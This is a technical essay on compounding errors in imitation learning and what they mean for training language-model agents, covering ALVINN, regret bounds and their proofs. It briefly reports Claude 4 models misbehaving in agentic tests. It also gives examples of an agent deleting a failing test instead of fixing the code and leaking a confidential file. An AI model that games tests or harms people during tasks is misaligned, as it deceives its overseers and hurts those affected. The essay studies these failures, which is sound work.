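# Compounding errors in imitation learning and the limits of aligning AI by demonstration

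## Imitation learning and how language-model agents are trained

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns how to act from recordings of someone else acting. Engineers have used it to steer cars, fly helicopters and control robot arms. Companies that build language models use it to teach the models to hold a conversation, call a software tool or turn down a request. Its best-known weakness is compounding errors. A small mistake puts the system in a situation the recordings don't cover, where it makes a worse mistake.

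Dean Pomerleau noticed this weakness as early as the late 1980s at Carnegie Mellon University, where he built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van from a camera image. *ALVINN* (1988) reports that the first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads and drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau wanted to train the next version on a person's driving, but he expected that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need examples of getting back to the road centre after a mistake.

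The next version did learn from a person. In Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, someone drives the van at about four miles an hour for about five minutes, and the network learns to predict the driver's steering direction from each camera image. Because a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, none of the images shows the van drifting towards the verge. The network will sometimes drift when it drives alone, and it has no examples of how to steer from there.

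Pomerleau generated the missing examples with software. It shifted and rotated each image 14 times, by up to 1.25 metres and 6 degrees, so that the van appeared to be elsewhere on the road. For each altered image, a simple steering model then calculated the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. With these extra images the network learned to recover, and it drove at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, for stretches of up to half a mile. Pomerleau could calculate what a driver would do in each altered image because he knew how far he had displaced it. Nobody has a comparable formula for what a careful engineer would do three hours into a debugging session that has gone wrong.

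### States, actions and regret

Theorists describe problems like ALVINN's as a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent is in some state (for ALVINN, what the camera shows) and takes an action (a steering direction). The state and action together determine the next state, perhaps with some chance involved. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in one task, and a trajectory is the step-by-step record of one whole task. ALVINN could process 25 images a second, so a two-minute drive at that rate had a horizon of 3,000.

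A reward is a number that says how good a step was, and R stands for the largest total reward that one trajectory can earn. The person or model whose behaviour the learner copies is the demonstrator. The technical literature says "expert", which is a little misleading, since Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress that the demonstrator can have any policy at all, good or bad. The theory measures the learner against the demonstrator and against nothing else:

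regret = (demonstrator's expected total reward) − (learner's expected total reward)

A faithful copy of a reckless driver therefore has a regret of zero.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. The engineer records n trajectories and fits a policy by supervised learning, with each state as an input and the demonstrator's action as its label. The learner never acts during training. The most common method chooses, from a class of policies, the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The problem is realizable if the class contains the demonstrator's policy and misspecified otherwise. ALVINN, which steered a vehicle from camera images using a network with five hidden units, was presumably misspecified.

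The error per step, ε, is how often the cloned policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's. Engineers usually estimate it on held-out recordings, which contain only states the demonstrator reached. This is a fair test in most supervised learning, where misreading one photograph doesn't change the next one, but a driver's mistakes change what the driver sees next. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a common gap between low error on held-out recordings and poor performance when the learner is in control. In the worst case, the damage from the learner's mistakes grows with the square of the horizon.

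### A language model as a policy

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, so it is already a policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action as the next token, and the next state as the same text with that token added to the end.

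An agent is a language model with tools. It can run a command or search a set of files, and it receives the result as more text. For agents, it is often more natural to count a whole turn as one action. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that repair software. Each action is a stretch of reasoning together with a tool call, and the state is the original request plus all earlier actions and results. The task ends when the agent declares itself finished or runs out of turns. A verifier then gives a reward of 1 if the repair passes the relevant tests and 0 otherwise. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats an entire tool call as a single action, with a reward only at the end.

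The meaning of any claim about long tasks depends on whether it counts turns or tokens. An agent that works for 50 turns and writes 400 tokens in each has a horizon of 50 turns or 20,000 tokens. An error rate of one in a thousand is excellent per turn, but the same rate per token would put at least one deviation in about a third of all turns if the errors are independent. Many of those deviations would be harmless changes of wording.

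A second difference from driving is that a language-model agent's past mistakes stay in its input word for word, whereas ALVINN's reached it only through the position of the van. If the agent guesses wrongly in turn 3 which file contains the bug, the guess is still there in turn 30, along with everything that followed from it. Its earlier actions can therefore affect its present decision by both of the routes that Spencer and colleagues distinguish: through their effects on the world, and directly, because the policy takes its own past actions as input.

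The demonstrator may be a human who writes example answers, but for agents it is now often a stronger language model. Li and colleagues, for instance, trained student models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on the behaviour of a 30-billion-parameter coding model. When the demonstrator is a model, its behaviour is itself a product of earlier training.

### The training stages

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a large collection of web pages, code and other writing. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, point out that this is a special case of behavioural cloning. The demonstrators are all the people who wrote the text, and they were not chosen for their conduct. The problem may well be misspecified too, because a model of limited size has to represent the distribution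 of all the text on the internet.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is also behavioural cloning, but the developer chooses the demonstrators. It trains the model to assign a high probability to the tokens in example responses or whole agent transcripts.

In reinforcement learning from human preferences, usually called RLHF, the model writes its own responses. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called the reward model, is trained to predict which one they will prefer. The language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This is not imitation learning, because nobody shows the model the right answer. RLHF is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on states it reached itself, whereas SFT is off-policy because someone else reached the states.

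Reinforcement learning on outcome rewards is also on-policy, but it scores the result, such as whether the tests pass or the sum is right, so each attempt gives the model little information. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student model that answers "21" to a mathematics question learns that 21 is wrong but not where it made the mistake.

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model. It has two forms, which behave quite differently on long tasks. The older form trains the student on text that the teacher wrote, which amounts to SFT with a machine demonstrator. *MOPD* (2026), which extends distillation to several teachers at once, notes that the student's own trajectories can drift away from this training data when the student is used. In the newer form, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.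 A token's score is the log probability the teacher gives it minus the log probability the student gave it, so the score is lowest for tokens that the student found likely and the teacher finds unlikely.

Thinking Machines Lab compares these training methods to learning chess. Training on outcome rewards is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games pass through positions a novice will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like having a teacher grade each of your moves. In one of the Lab's examples, the student model answers a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were pure arithmetic, ignoring that ice melts. The teacher penalizes the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning most heavily. It doesn't penalize the final answer, which is also wrong, because that answer was entirely predictable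 from the text before it.

| Stage | Who writes the text | What the model learns from | Imitation? | On-policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly people, for other purposes | Each next token | Yes | No |
| SFT | Human writers or a stronger model | Each token of the example | Yes | No |
| RL from human preferences | The model itself | A reward model's score | No | Yes |
| RL on outcome rewards | The model itself | One score per attempt | No | Yes |
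| Off-policy distillation | The teacher | Each token of the teacher's text | Yes | No |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's score for each token | Yes | Yes |

The last row matters most for compounding errors because it shows that imitation can be on-policy. Interactive imitation, an older method in which the demonstrator labels the correct action in states the learner reached, is also on-policy. On-policy distillation is already common in industry. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it.

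Real pipelines mix these stages. Meta's report on a small agent model, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), describes pretraining the model largely to match the token probabilities of a bigger model, Muse Spark. A middle phase adds agent transcripts. The model then goes through SFT, on-policy distillation from Muse Spark, and reinforcement learning that combines human preferences with checks on task success. Meta found that including on-policy distillation gave better results than going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning.

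One detail of Meta's data preparation resembles ALVINN's training. When a demonstration reached its goal but included a bad tool call, the team switched off training on that call and could keep the rest. The student then does not learn to make the bad call, but it may still learn from what the demonstrator did next. This provides a modest number of examples of recovering from the demonstrator's mistakes, but not from the student's own.

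### Two ways to meet an unfamiliar situation

Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. It has two sources, and people often treat evidence about one as conclusive evidence about the other.

One source of distribution shift is the learner itself. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car that learns from a human driver when to brake. In the recordings, the best predictor of braking now is having braked a moment ago, so the learner relies on that. If it then brakes by mistake, its input now shows that it has just braked, so it brakes again and stays stopped when the human would have driven on. This is learner-induced shift, because the situation would not have arisen without the learner's mistake.

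The other source is a coverage gap in the demonstrations. When ALVINN still trained on synthetic roads, some of those roads curved less than the real test road did. Pomerleau recalls in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a sharp bend confused the network. The network had made no earlier error, and a perfect driver would have reached the same bend. One test for a coverage gap is whether the demonstrator would have met the same situation when doing the task in the learner's place.

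Coverage gaps and learner-induced shift need different remedies. More varied demonstrations can close a coverage gap, but they may do little for learner-induced shift if every demonstrator is too skilled to reach the bad states that the learner's mistakes lead to. Training on the learner's own trajectories addresses learner-induced shift, but those trajectories start from tasks the trainers supply, so any kind of task they leave out is still missing from the training data.

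Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models, some of which misbehaved in tests that gave them tools and an opportunity to do harm. *Teaching Claude why* explains that most of Anthropic's alignment training at the time was RLHF on ordinary chat, without tools. This had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents. Although RLHF is on-policy, training on chat left a gap when the models acted as agents. In a fuller account, Anthropic suggests that the models then fell back on what they had learned in pretraining.

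### Rewards for conduct

An agent can finish its task without behaving as its demonstrators would want, for example by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code. The theory of imitation learning applies to both task completion and behavior, because the reward can measure either. In imitation learning, the learner never observes the reward, and the demonstrations do not record it. Foster and colleagues define regret against such a reward function, which could score honesty or speed. Spencer and colleagues allow the cost to be any mismatch with the demonstrator.

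Rohatgi and colleagues state the point most generally. For any function that scores a whole output between 0 and 1, the learner's average score falls short of the demonstrator's by at most the Hellinger distance between their distributions over complete outputs. Hellinger distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Their examples of scores are coherence and the correctness of a proof, but the score could also be 1 if the agent left other people's files alone and 0 if it did not. A bound on the shortfall, or regret, would then be a limited statement about alignment, because it is relative to the demonstrator and concerns averages. If the demonstrator damages someone's files in one task out of a hundred, a learner with a regret of 0.01 may do so in two.

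The bound also covers every such score at once, including scores nobody specified, because a learner whose whole trajectories resemble the demonstrator's must score similarly on all of them. Reinforcement learning offers no equivalent guarantee, because it trains the agent to increase the rewards its designers chose and leaves its other behavior unconstrained. For example, when Meta's team trained *Muse Glimmer 30B* to complete tasks for its user, the team had to add a separate penalty for telling third parties more than they needed to know.

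## The proof that small imitation errors can grow with the square of task length

Developers can rarely measure how closely an agent's whole trajectories resemble its demonstrator's, but they can much more easily measure ε, the agent's error per step on held-out recordings. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the regret of a policy with a given ε grows, in the worst case, with the square of the horizon.

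They count costs where the previous definitions counted rewards. Each step costs between 0 and 1, so a whole task costs at most H, and regret is the learner's expected total cost minus the demonstrator's. The error rate ε is an average over the H steps, and it covers only the states that the demonstrator reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem in one line:

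regret ≤ εH²

The theorem holds for any costs in that range. In ordinary supervised learning, H predictions would produce about εH mistakes, but the theorem allows H times as much.

### The proof

The proof is easiest for a deterministic demonstrator, one that always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. Suppose the learner and the demonstrator each work on a copy of the task, and chance affects both copies in the same way, so that if both take the same action in the same state, they reach the same next state. Let ε₁ be the learner's error rate at step 1, ε₂ its rate at step 2, and so on. Their average is ε, so they add up to Hε.

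1. Until the learner's first error, the two copies are identical. The learner sees only states that the demonstrator also sees, and pays the same costs.
2. To make its first error at step t, the learner has to choose wrongly in a state that the demonstrator reached at step t. The probability of that is at most εₜ. The probability of at least one error by step t is therefore at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ, whether or not the errors are independent.
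3. After the first error the learner may be anywhere, and ε carries no information about how it behaves there. The proof assumes the worst, which is an extra cost of 1 at the step of the error and at every step after it. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most the probability of an error by step t.
4. Adding up the steps, ε₁ counts H times, because an error at step 1 can spoil all H steps. ε₂ counts H − 1 times, and the last error rate counts once:

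regret ≤ Hε₁ + (H − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_H

Each multiplier is at most H, and the error rates add up to Hε, so the total is at most H × Hε = εH².

If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is εH(H + 1)/2, roughly half the bound. It reaches the full εH² only if all the error occurs at the first step.

The bound has two factors of H because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make a first error and leaves more steps for that error to spoil. Only the second factor depends on the pessimistic assumption in step 3.

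### A worked example

Take a learner that errs once in a thousand steps, so ε = 0.001, and a demonstrator whose cost is always 0. Suppose that a slip cannot be undone, and that the learner pays 1 at the step where it slips and 1 at every step from then on. The cost at step t is 1 if the learner has slipped by then, which has probability 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Summing over the task gives

expected cost = H − (0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999ᴴ) = H − 999 × (1 − 0.999ᴴ)

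For H = 100, 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.9048, and the expected cost is 100 − 999 × 0.0952, or about 4.9. For H = 1,000, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.3677, and the expected cost is 1,000 − 999 × 0.6323, or about 368.

Now suppose the learner repairs each slip in one step, so that each slip costs 1. The expected cost is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 for the short task and 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 for the long one.

| Horizon H | Chance of at least one slip | Expected cost if a slip is permanent | Expected cost if a slip lasts one step | Bound: εH², or H if smaller |
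|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9,001 | 10 | 10,000 |

When slips are permanent, lengthening a task from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the expected number of spoiled steps by about 75. The learner is more likely to slip at some point (63% against 9.5%), and a slip spoils about 583 steps on average instead of 51. Going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 multiplies the expected number by only about 24, because the learner is almost certain to slip in the longer task and can't spoil more than H steps. The growth is quadratic only when the task is much shorter than 1/ε, which is 1,000 steps here.

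A developer who tested both learners on held-out recordings would find the same 99.9% accuracy for each.

The square also depends on the agent having reward to lose at every step. If a coding agent's only reward is a 1 at the end, R is 1 instead of H. A slip can then lose at most 1, so steps 1 and 2 of the proof are enough to show that regret is at most εH. The relevant column for such an agent is the chance of at least one slip, which still rises as tasks get longer but never grows faster than H.

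### Environments that reach the bound

A cleverer proof might have avoided the pessimism of step 3. Ross and Bagnell ruled this out with an example, for which Ross and colleagues give the formula

learner's cost = (1 − εH) × demonstrator's cost + εH²

The learner's expected cost can grow with the square of the task length, H, if it does as well as the demonstrator most of the time but incurs the full cost of H with probability εH. All of its error falls on one decision, so an error rate of εH on that step averages to ε over the H steps.

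Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that moves from left to right across a grid with three rows. At each step it can go up a row, go down a row or keep straight, and it earns reward for being in the top two rows. The demonstrator always stays in the middle row. The learner also goes straight, except that at the second step it moves down with probability εH. It then stays in the bottom row to the end, because it has only ever seen the demonstrator go straight. Its expected loss is εH(H − 1). With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, it has a 10% chance of losing the reward for 99 steps, so its expected loss is 9.9, about twice the 4.9 of the learner whose errors are spread evenly.

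The learner in this grid could move up from the bottom row to the middle row, but no demonstration contains the bottom row, so it has not learned to make that move. If it fell off a cliff instead, even the demonstrator could not get back. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021), an earlier paper by the same researchers, analyses an environment called CLIFF and shows that where mistakes cannot be undone, an error rate of κ in a single state can produce a performance gap on the order of κH². To reduce that gap to κH, the learner's error rate would have to shrink in proportion to 1/H, so that it made fewer mistakes per step as tasks got longer. Recoverability, meaning whether the demonstrator could recover if it took over after a mistake, matters a great deal for methods that correct the learner during training.

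An error can also persist because the learner's earlier answers become part of its input. *Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017), a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, describes a game with two buttons, labelled 0 and 1. In each round the player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1. In the first round the right button is the one in the picture. In later rounds it is 1 if the picture differs from the player's previous answer and 0 if they match. A player who slips once and then follows the rule perfectly will be wrong in every later round, because each answer is based on the wrong one before it. Only a second slip would make the answers right again, and a demonstrator who never slips provides no example of one.

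The expected number of mistakes in a game like this follows a formula that Kääriäinen derived for sequence prediction in 2006 and that Ross and colleagues quote. For ε = 0.001, it gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 rounds and 284 in 1,000. These totals are a little lower than they would be if slips were permanent, because a second slip sometimes cancels the first. In Kääriäinen's problem, the predictor trains with the correct previous output as its input, but then has to use its own previous output. A language model trained by supervised fine-tuning is in the same position. A running total kept by hand behaves like the button game, because one wrong entry makes every later total wrong even if every later addition is right.

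### A limit on every algorithm

These examples establish that a policy with error rate ε can lose about εH², but not that a learner has to end up with such a policy. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that behavioural cloning has no regret on Ross and Bagnell's own example after a single demonstration. This is because the demonstration includes the one decision that matters, and the learner copies it.

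Rajaraman and colleagues ask instead what the best possible algorithm could do with n demonstrations in the worst possible environment. If S is the number of states, they prove that some environment forces every algorithm to a regret of at least

SH²/n, or H if that is smaller,

apart from a constant factor.

The setting is "tabular", meaning that there are finitely many states and learning about one gives the learner no information about the others. The right action in a state may also change from one step to the next, so a demonstration in a state at step 3 doesn't help if the learner reaches that state at step 4. The learner doesn't know how actions change the state, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The limit holds even for a deterministic demonstrator, which should be the easiest kind to copy.

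In any ordinary state of the environment they construct, the demonstrator's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a new state at random. Any other action leads to a bad state with no exit and no reward. One ordinary state is common, and the other S − 2 are rare, each coming up with probability 1/(n + 1) at any given step.

This rarity is matched to the size of the dataset, so the probability that a particular rare state is missing at a particular step from all n demonstrations is about 1/e, or 37%. The chance of meeting a state that the demonstrations never showed at that step is therefore roughly proportional to S/n. The learner can only guess there, and a wrong guess ends its chances of reward. This is the same situation as the worked example with permanent slips, with an error rate of order S/n. Substituting S/n for ε turns εH² into SH²/n.

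Being able to ask the demonstrator questions does not help the learner here. Rajaraman and colleagues also consider a learner that has no recordings but plays n episodes itself, and can ask the demonstrator for the right action in every state it reaches. If it ever ignores the answer, it drops into the bad state, where it can learn nothing useful from the demonstrator. It therefore learns most by following every answer, which over n episodes produces the same data as n recorded demonstrations. Interactive imitation can still do much better than cloning in other environments, but only because of some property of the environment, such as recoverability.

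Behavioural cloning reaches this limit. With a deterministic demonstrator, a policy that copies the recorded actions and acts arbitrarily elsewhere has regret of at most order SH²/n. For a demonstrator that acts partly at random, Rajaraman and colleagues prove the same bound with an extra factor of log n. So in this setting cloning is about as good as any method can be in the worst case, but a task twice as long still needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the total regret the same.

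The learner can do better if it has an exact model of what each action leads to. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that splits the recordings into two halves and copies the demonstrator in every state that appears in the first half. In the remaining states, it uses the model to choose actions that take it where the second half of the recordings went. With a deterministic demonstrator, its regret is of order SH^1.5/n. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), a follow-up involving several of the same researchers, proves that the exponent of 1.5 is the best possible in general. Ignoring constants, this bound is about 32 times smaller than one of order H² for a task of 1,000 steps.

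The assumption of a separate policy for each step fits language models worst. A neural network applies the same weights at step 300 as at step 3, so it can learn something about all the other steps from an example at one. Foster and colleagues place the H² result of Rajaraman and colleagues in the case where steps share no parameters, and prove that when steps do share them, cloning by maximum likelihood can avoid quadratic growth under further conditions. I would not read the tabular limit as a forecast for a coding agent, but it does rule out any general theorem that some way of using or requesting demonstrations avoids quadratic growth in every environment.

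### What the bound predicts about a particular agent

An agent's ε and H set only an upper bound on its regret. In the worked example, the two learners had the same bound at 1,000 steps, but one lost 368 and the other lost 1. The difference depends on how long a mistake keeps adding to the loss. If the learner always returns to the demonstrator's path within k steps of a mistake, the same reasoning gives a regret of at most about εHk. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, therefore recommends reading the theorem's horizon as an effective one, meaning how far a single mistake can propagate, rather than as the number of decisions. For tasks with no fixed end, in which each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) derives a similar bound with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H. If γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100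 however long the agent runs.

Bagnell's example of a real failure is a car in a video game that learned to steer from a person's driving. Its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, but it failed three or four times per lap, and more data of the same kind didn't fix this. Its errors clearly compounded, but the car evidently carried on after each failure, so one would expect ten times as many failures in ten laps as in one, not a hundred times as many.

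The theorem is most useful as a guarantee. To be sure of an extra cost of no more than 1, a developer needs an error rate below 1 in 2,500 per turn over 50 turns, and below 1 in a million over 1,000 turns. Counted in tokens, a 20,000-token task would need fewer than one deviation in 400 million, and at any realistic rate the theorem gives only the ceiling of H, which was already known. This is not evidence that the agent will fail, because the theorem assumes the worst outcome after every deviation, even a harmless one.

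The timing of errors also matters, but an average error rate doesn't show it. In the sum at the end of the proof, an error at the first step has weight H and an error at the last step has weight 1. An agent that sometimes misreads the request in its first turn can have the same ε as one that sometimes garbles its last message, even though misreading the request can do far more harm.

The same agent can also have a short effective horizon for one kind of cost and a long one for another. Suppose it posts a customer's confidential file to a public page at turn 5, then completes the task perfectly. If the cost measures only task completion, the slip adds nothing. If the cost is 1 for every turn that the file stays public, the slip may add 1 for every remaining turn, and taking the page down doesn't remove copies people have already made. A rude message at turn 5 looks more like the slip that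 lasts one step, but it stays in the agent's input and may make the next message ruder. Recordings of a polite demonstrator don't show what follows a rude message, so the only way to find out is to run the agent and read what it writes next.

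## When the quadratic growth disappears, and when it stays

The εH² bound takes the error rate ε as given. How far additional demonstrations reduce ε depends on the demonstrator and on the class of policies that training searches.

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes, assuming unlimited demonstrations. In the easy regime, the problem is realizable, so enough data brings ε to zero. In the "Goldilocks" regime, the problem is misspecified and some error remains, but the demonstrator visits every state at least occasionally, so the demonstrations include examples of recovery. In the hard regime, the problem is misspecified and the learner can reach states that the demonstrator never visits, so regret can grow as εH² however many demonstrations the developer collects.

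For behavioural cloning in the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ CμεH, or εH² if that is smaller.

Here μ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over afterwards, and C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the demonstrator does. With ε = 0.001, H = 1,000, μ = 1 and C = 20, the bound is 20 instead of 1,000. A learner that can practise in a simulator can remove C from the bound by giving more weight to demonstrations of the states it visits often. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems belong in this regime.

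### Whole trajectories instead of single steps

With a limited number of demonstrations, even the easy regime seemed to have quadratic growth. The older analysis bounds the average error per step at order log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, then multiplies that bound by RH to account for the reward those errors can lose. If the agent can earn 1 at every step, R equals H, so the final bound grows with H².

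Foster and colleagues removed a factor of H by bounding the difference between whole trajectories directly. The idea is easiest to see when the demonstrator and all the candidates are deterministic.

1. Take a candidate that would disagree with the demonstrator at least once in a fraction p of tasks. The chance that n demonstrations never expose it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn).
2. There are |Π| candidates, so the chance that any candidate this bad survives is at most |Π|e^(−pn).
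3. Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ gives p = log(|Π|/δ)/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving candidate disagrees with the demonstrator in no more than that fraction of tasks.
4. Until the first disagreement the learner is on the demonstrator's path, and afterwards it can lose at most R. Its regret is therefore at most R × p.

This argument does not depend on the horizon. With 2.4 million candidates, 16,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, the learner departs from the demonstrator in at most 0.12% of tasks, whether a task has 50 steps or 5,000.

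The older analysis combined two worst cases that cannot happen together. The average error per step reaches log|Π|/n only if the errors are concentrated in a few tasks, where the learner is wrong throughout. The extra factor of H applies only if each error spoils a different task.

The full theorem also covers candidates that assign probabilities to actions, as language models do. Choosing the candidate that makes the recorded actions most probable (maximum likelihood, or minimizing the log loss) keeps the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's trajectories small, and for a deterministic demonstrator the regret is at most 4R times that squared distance. Foster and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

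regret ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n

For the same 16,000 demonstrations, this gives 0.01R.

The result requires realizability, since step 3 assumes that the right policy is among the candidates, and a policy that shares its parameters across time steps. If the learner instead chooses separately among ten rules at each step, there are 10ᴴ candidates, so log|Π| is about 2.3H and the bound regains a factor of H, as in Rajaraman and colleagues' tabular setting. Regret is also independent of H only if the total reward R is. With a reward at every step, regret grows linearly with H, and Foster and colleagues prove that no method can do better for every policy class, even if it can query the demonstrator and mistakes are easy to repair.

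### Demonstrators who don't always do the same thing

Human text is stochastic. The same person might open the same email with "Hello" or "Hi", so the elimination argument fails at step 1. A recording that contains "Hi" doesn't show that a candidate predicting "Hello" is wrong. The learner has to estimate probabilities instead, which takes more data.

Foster and colleagues show that regret then shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If the learner earns reward at every step, it may need on the order of H² demonstrations to learn anything useful, even when there are only two candidate policies and it can question the demonstrator.

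The table gives the order of the regret in each case, ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors. L is log|Π|, and L₁ is the logarithm of the number of candidates at a single step.

| Reward | Deterministic, shared parameters | Deterministic, separate parameters | Stochastic, shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most R for the whole task | RL/n | RHL₁/n | R√(L/n) |
| Up to 1 at every step (R = H) | HL/n | H²L₁/n | H√(L/n) |

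The last column is a worst case. The slow term depends on how much the demonstrator's random choices affect its expected reward. When those choices don't affect the outcome, as when choosing between "Hello" and "Hi" has no effect on whether a program passes its tests, the rate returns to roughly 1/n. Variation that does matter, such as whether a reviewer checks a risky change, takes many demonstrations to learn accurately.

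### Walking, video games and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction with neural networks as demonstrators. For each task, they trained a second network of the same architecture on the demonstrator's trajectories, and they scaled the rewards so that longer tasks were not worth more. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated figure walks on two legs, and BeamRider, an Atari game where the player shoots at enemy ships. As the horizon grew, regret hardly changed in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples.

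These experiments met the theorem's conditions by design. Using the same architecture made the problem realizable, and the demonstrators were deterministic because they always took their preferred action. The walking task also changes little between step 40 and step 400. Spencer and colleagues had already placed Walker2d in the easy regime. With only 25 demonstrations, their cloned policies averaged 5,349, compared with the demonstrator's 5,496. The flat curves support the theorem, but they are weak evidence about problems where its conditions fail.

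The result was different in the test closest to language, where a small GPT-2-style transformer had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets, closing each one in the right order. It scored 1 for a valid string. Its regret rose with the length of the string, even though it used the same weights at every step. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the policy becoming more complex as strings get longer. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the demonstrator network's weights, also rose with length.

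*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), a paper about command-line agents, proves that the number of distinguishable policies can rise as the horizon grows but never falls. This is because two policies that behave differently within a short horizon also differ within a longer one, while two that look identical for 50 steps may differ at step 51. Sharing weights removes one source of growth, but longer tasks are often harder to learn.

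### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

When the problem is misspecified, training should ideally still find the best candidate, or one nearly as good. Rohatgi and colleagues measure how far it falls short with an approximation factor. With unlimited data, this is the learner's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator divided by the best candidate's.

For ordinary next-token training, the factor can grow in proportion to H. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*. Each task consists of 10,000 tokens, each 0 or 1, and the model has a single adjustable number θ between 0 and 1.

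In 9,999 of every 10,000 tasks, the demonstrator's tokens are fair coin flips, which the model reproduces exactly if θ = 0. In the other task, the demonstrator writes only 1s, and a higher θ makes 1s more likely. Setting θ = 0 is best because it fails only in that one task.

Maximum likelihood gives θ = 1, because the log loss summed over all 10,000 tokens of the rare task outweighs the smaller penalties everywhere else. The coin flips now come up 1 with a probability of 50.25%, so an ordinary output has about 25 too many 1s, or half a standard deviation. The model still fails the rare task, because it gives each 1 a probability of only 73% and the task requires 10,000 in a row.

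Rohatgi and colleagues note that, for generated text and a total reward between 0 and 1, the worst possible regret equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator give to the same event. This distance is about 0.0001 for θ = 0 and about 0.2 for θ = 1.

Learner-induced shift has no effect in this example because each token is independent of the ones before it. Performance worsens with length because of what the training objective rewards, and showing the model its own outputs would not obviously change that.

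Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the log loss. Any objective that sums a separate loss for each token has an approximation factor of at least order H in some environment. Their theorem also covers some interactive methods. However, this is a worst-case result. In the example used to prove it, the policy shares no parameters between steps, and the best candidate's squared distance from the demonstrator is only 2⁻ᴴ. The theorem rules out a general guarantee but does not establish how large the effect is in a real language model. The factor also multiplies a squared distance, so the corresponding bound on regret grows only with √H.

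In principle, a statistical method called the ρ-estimator avoids this growth because its approximation factor is constant. It compares every pair of candidates on whole trajectories, using a bounded score instead of the logarithm so that no single improbable trajectory can dominate. But it requires finding the candidate that loses by the least in its worst comparison, which is impractical for a large network.

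Rohatgi and colleagues also study a simplified language model that computes its next-token probabilities from a fixed list of features. They show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor from growing roughly like some power of H. For the version with a two-token vocabulary, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm with a factor of order √H, which for 10,000 tokens is 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. They also proved that no efficient algorithm that returns a model from the same class can do better, unless problems that most computer scientists believe to be hard are easy.

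*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) gives some experimental evidence that misspecification matters more than a shortage of data. In its tasks, the learner sees only part of the state. The error of behavioural cloning depended strongly on the horizon, while the error of a method that trains on the learner's own states depended on it less. The paper contrasts this with Foster and colleagues' results on similar tasks, where the problem was realizable and the error stayed flat as the horizon grew.

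### Continuous actions

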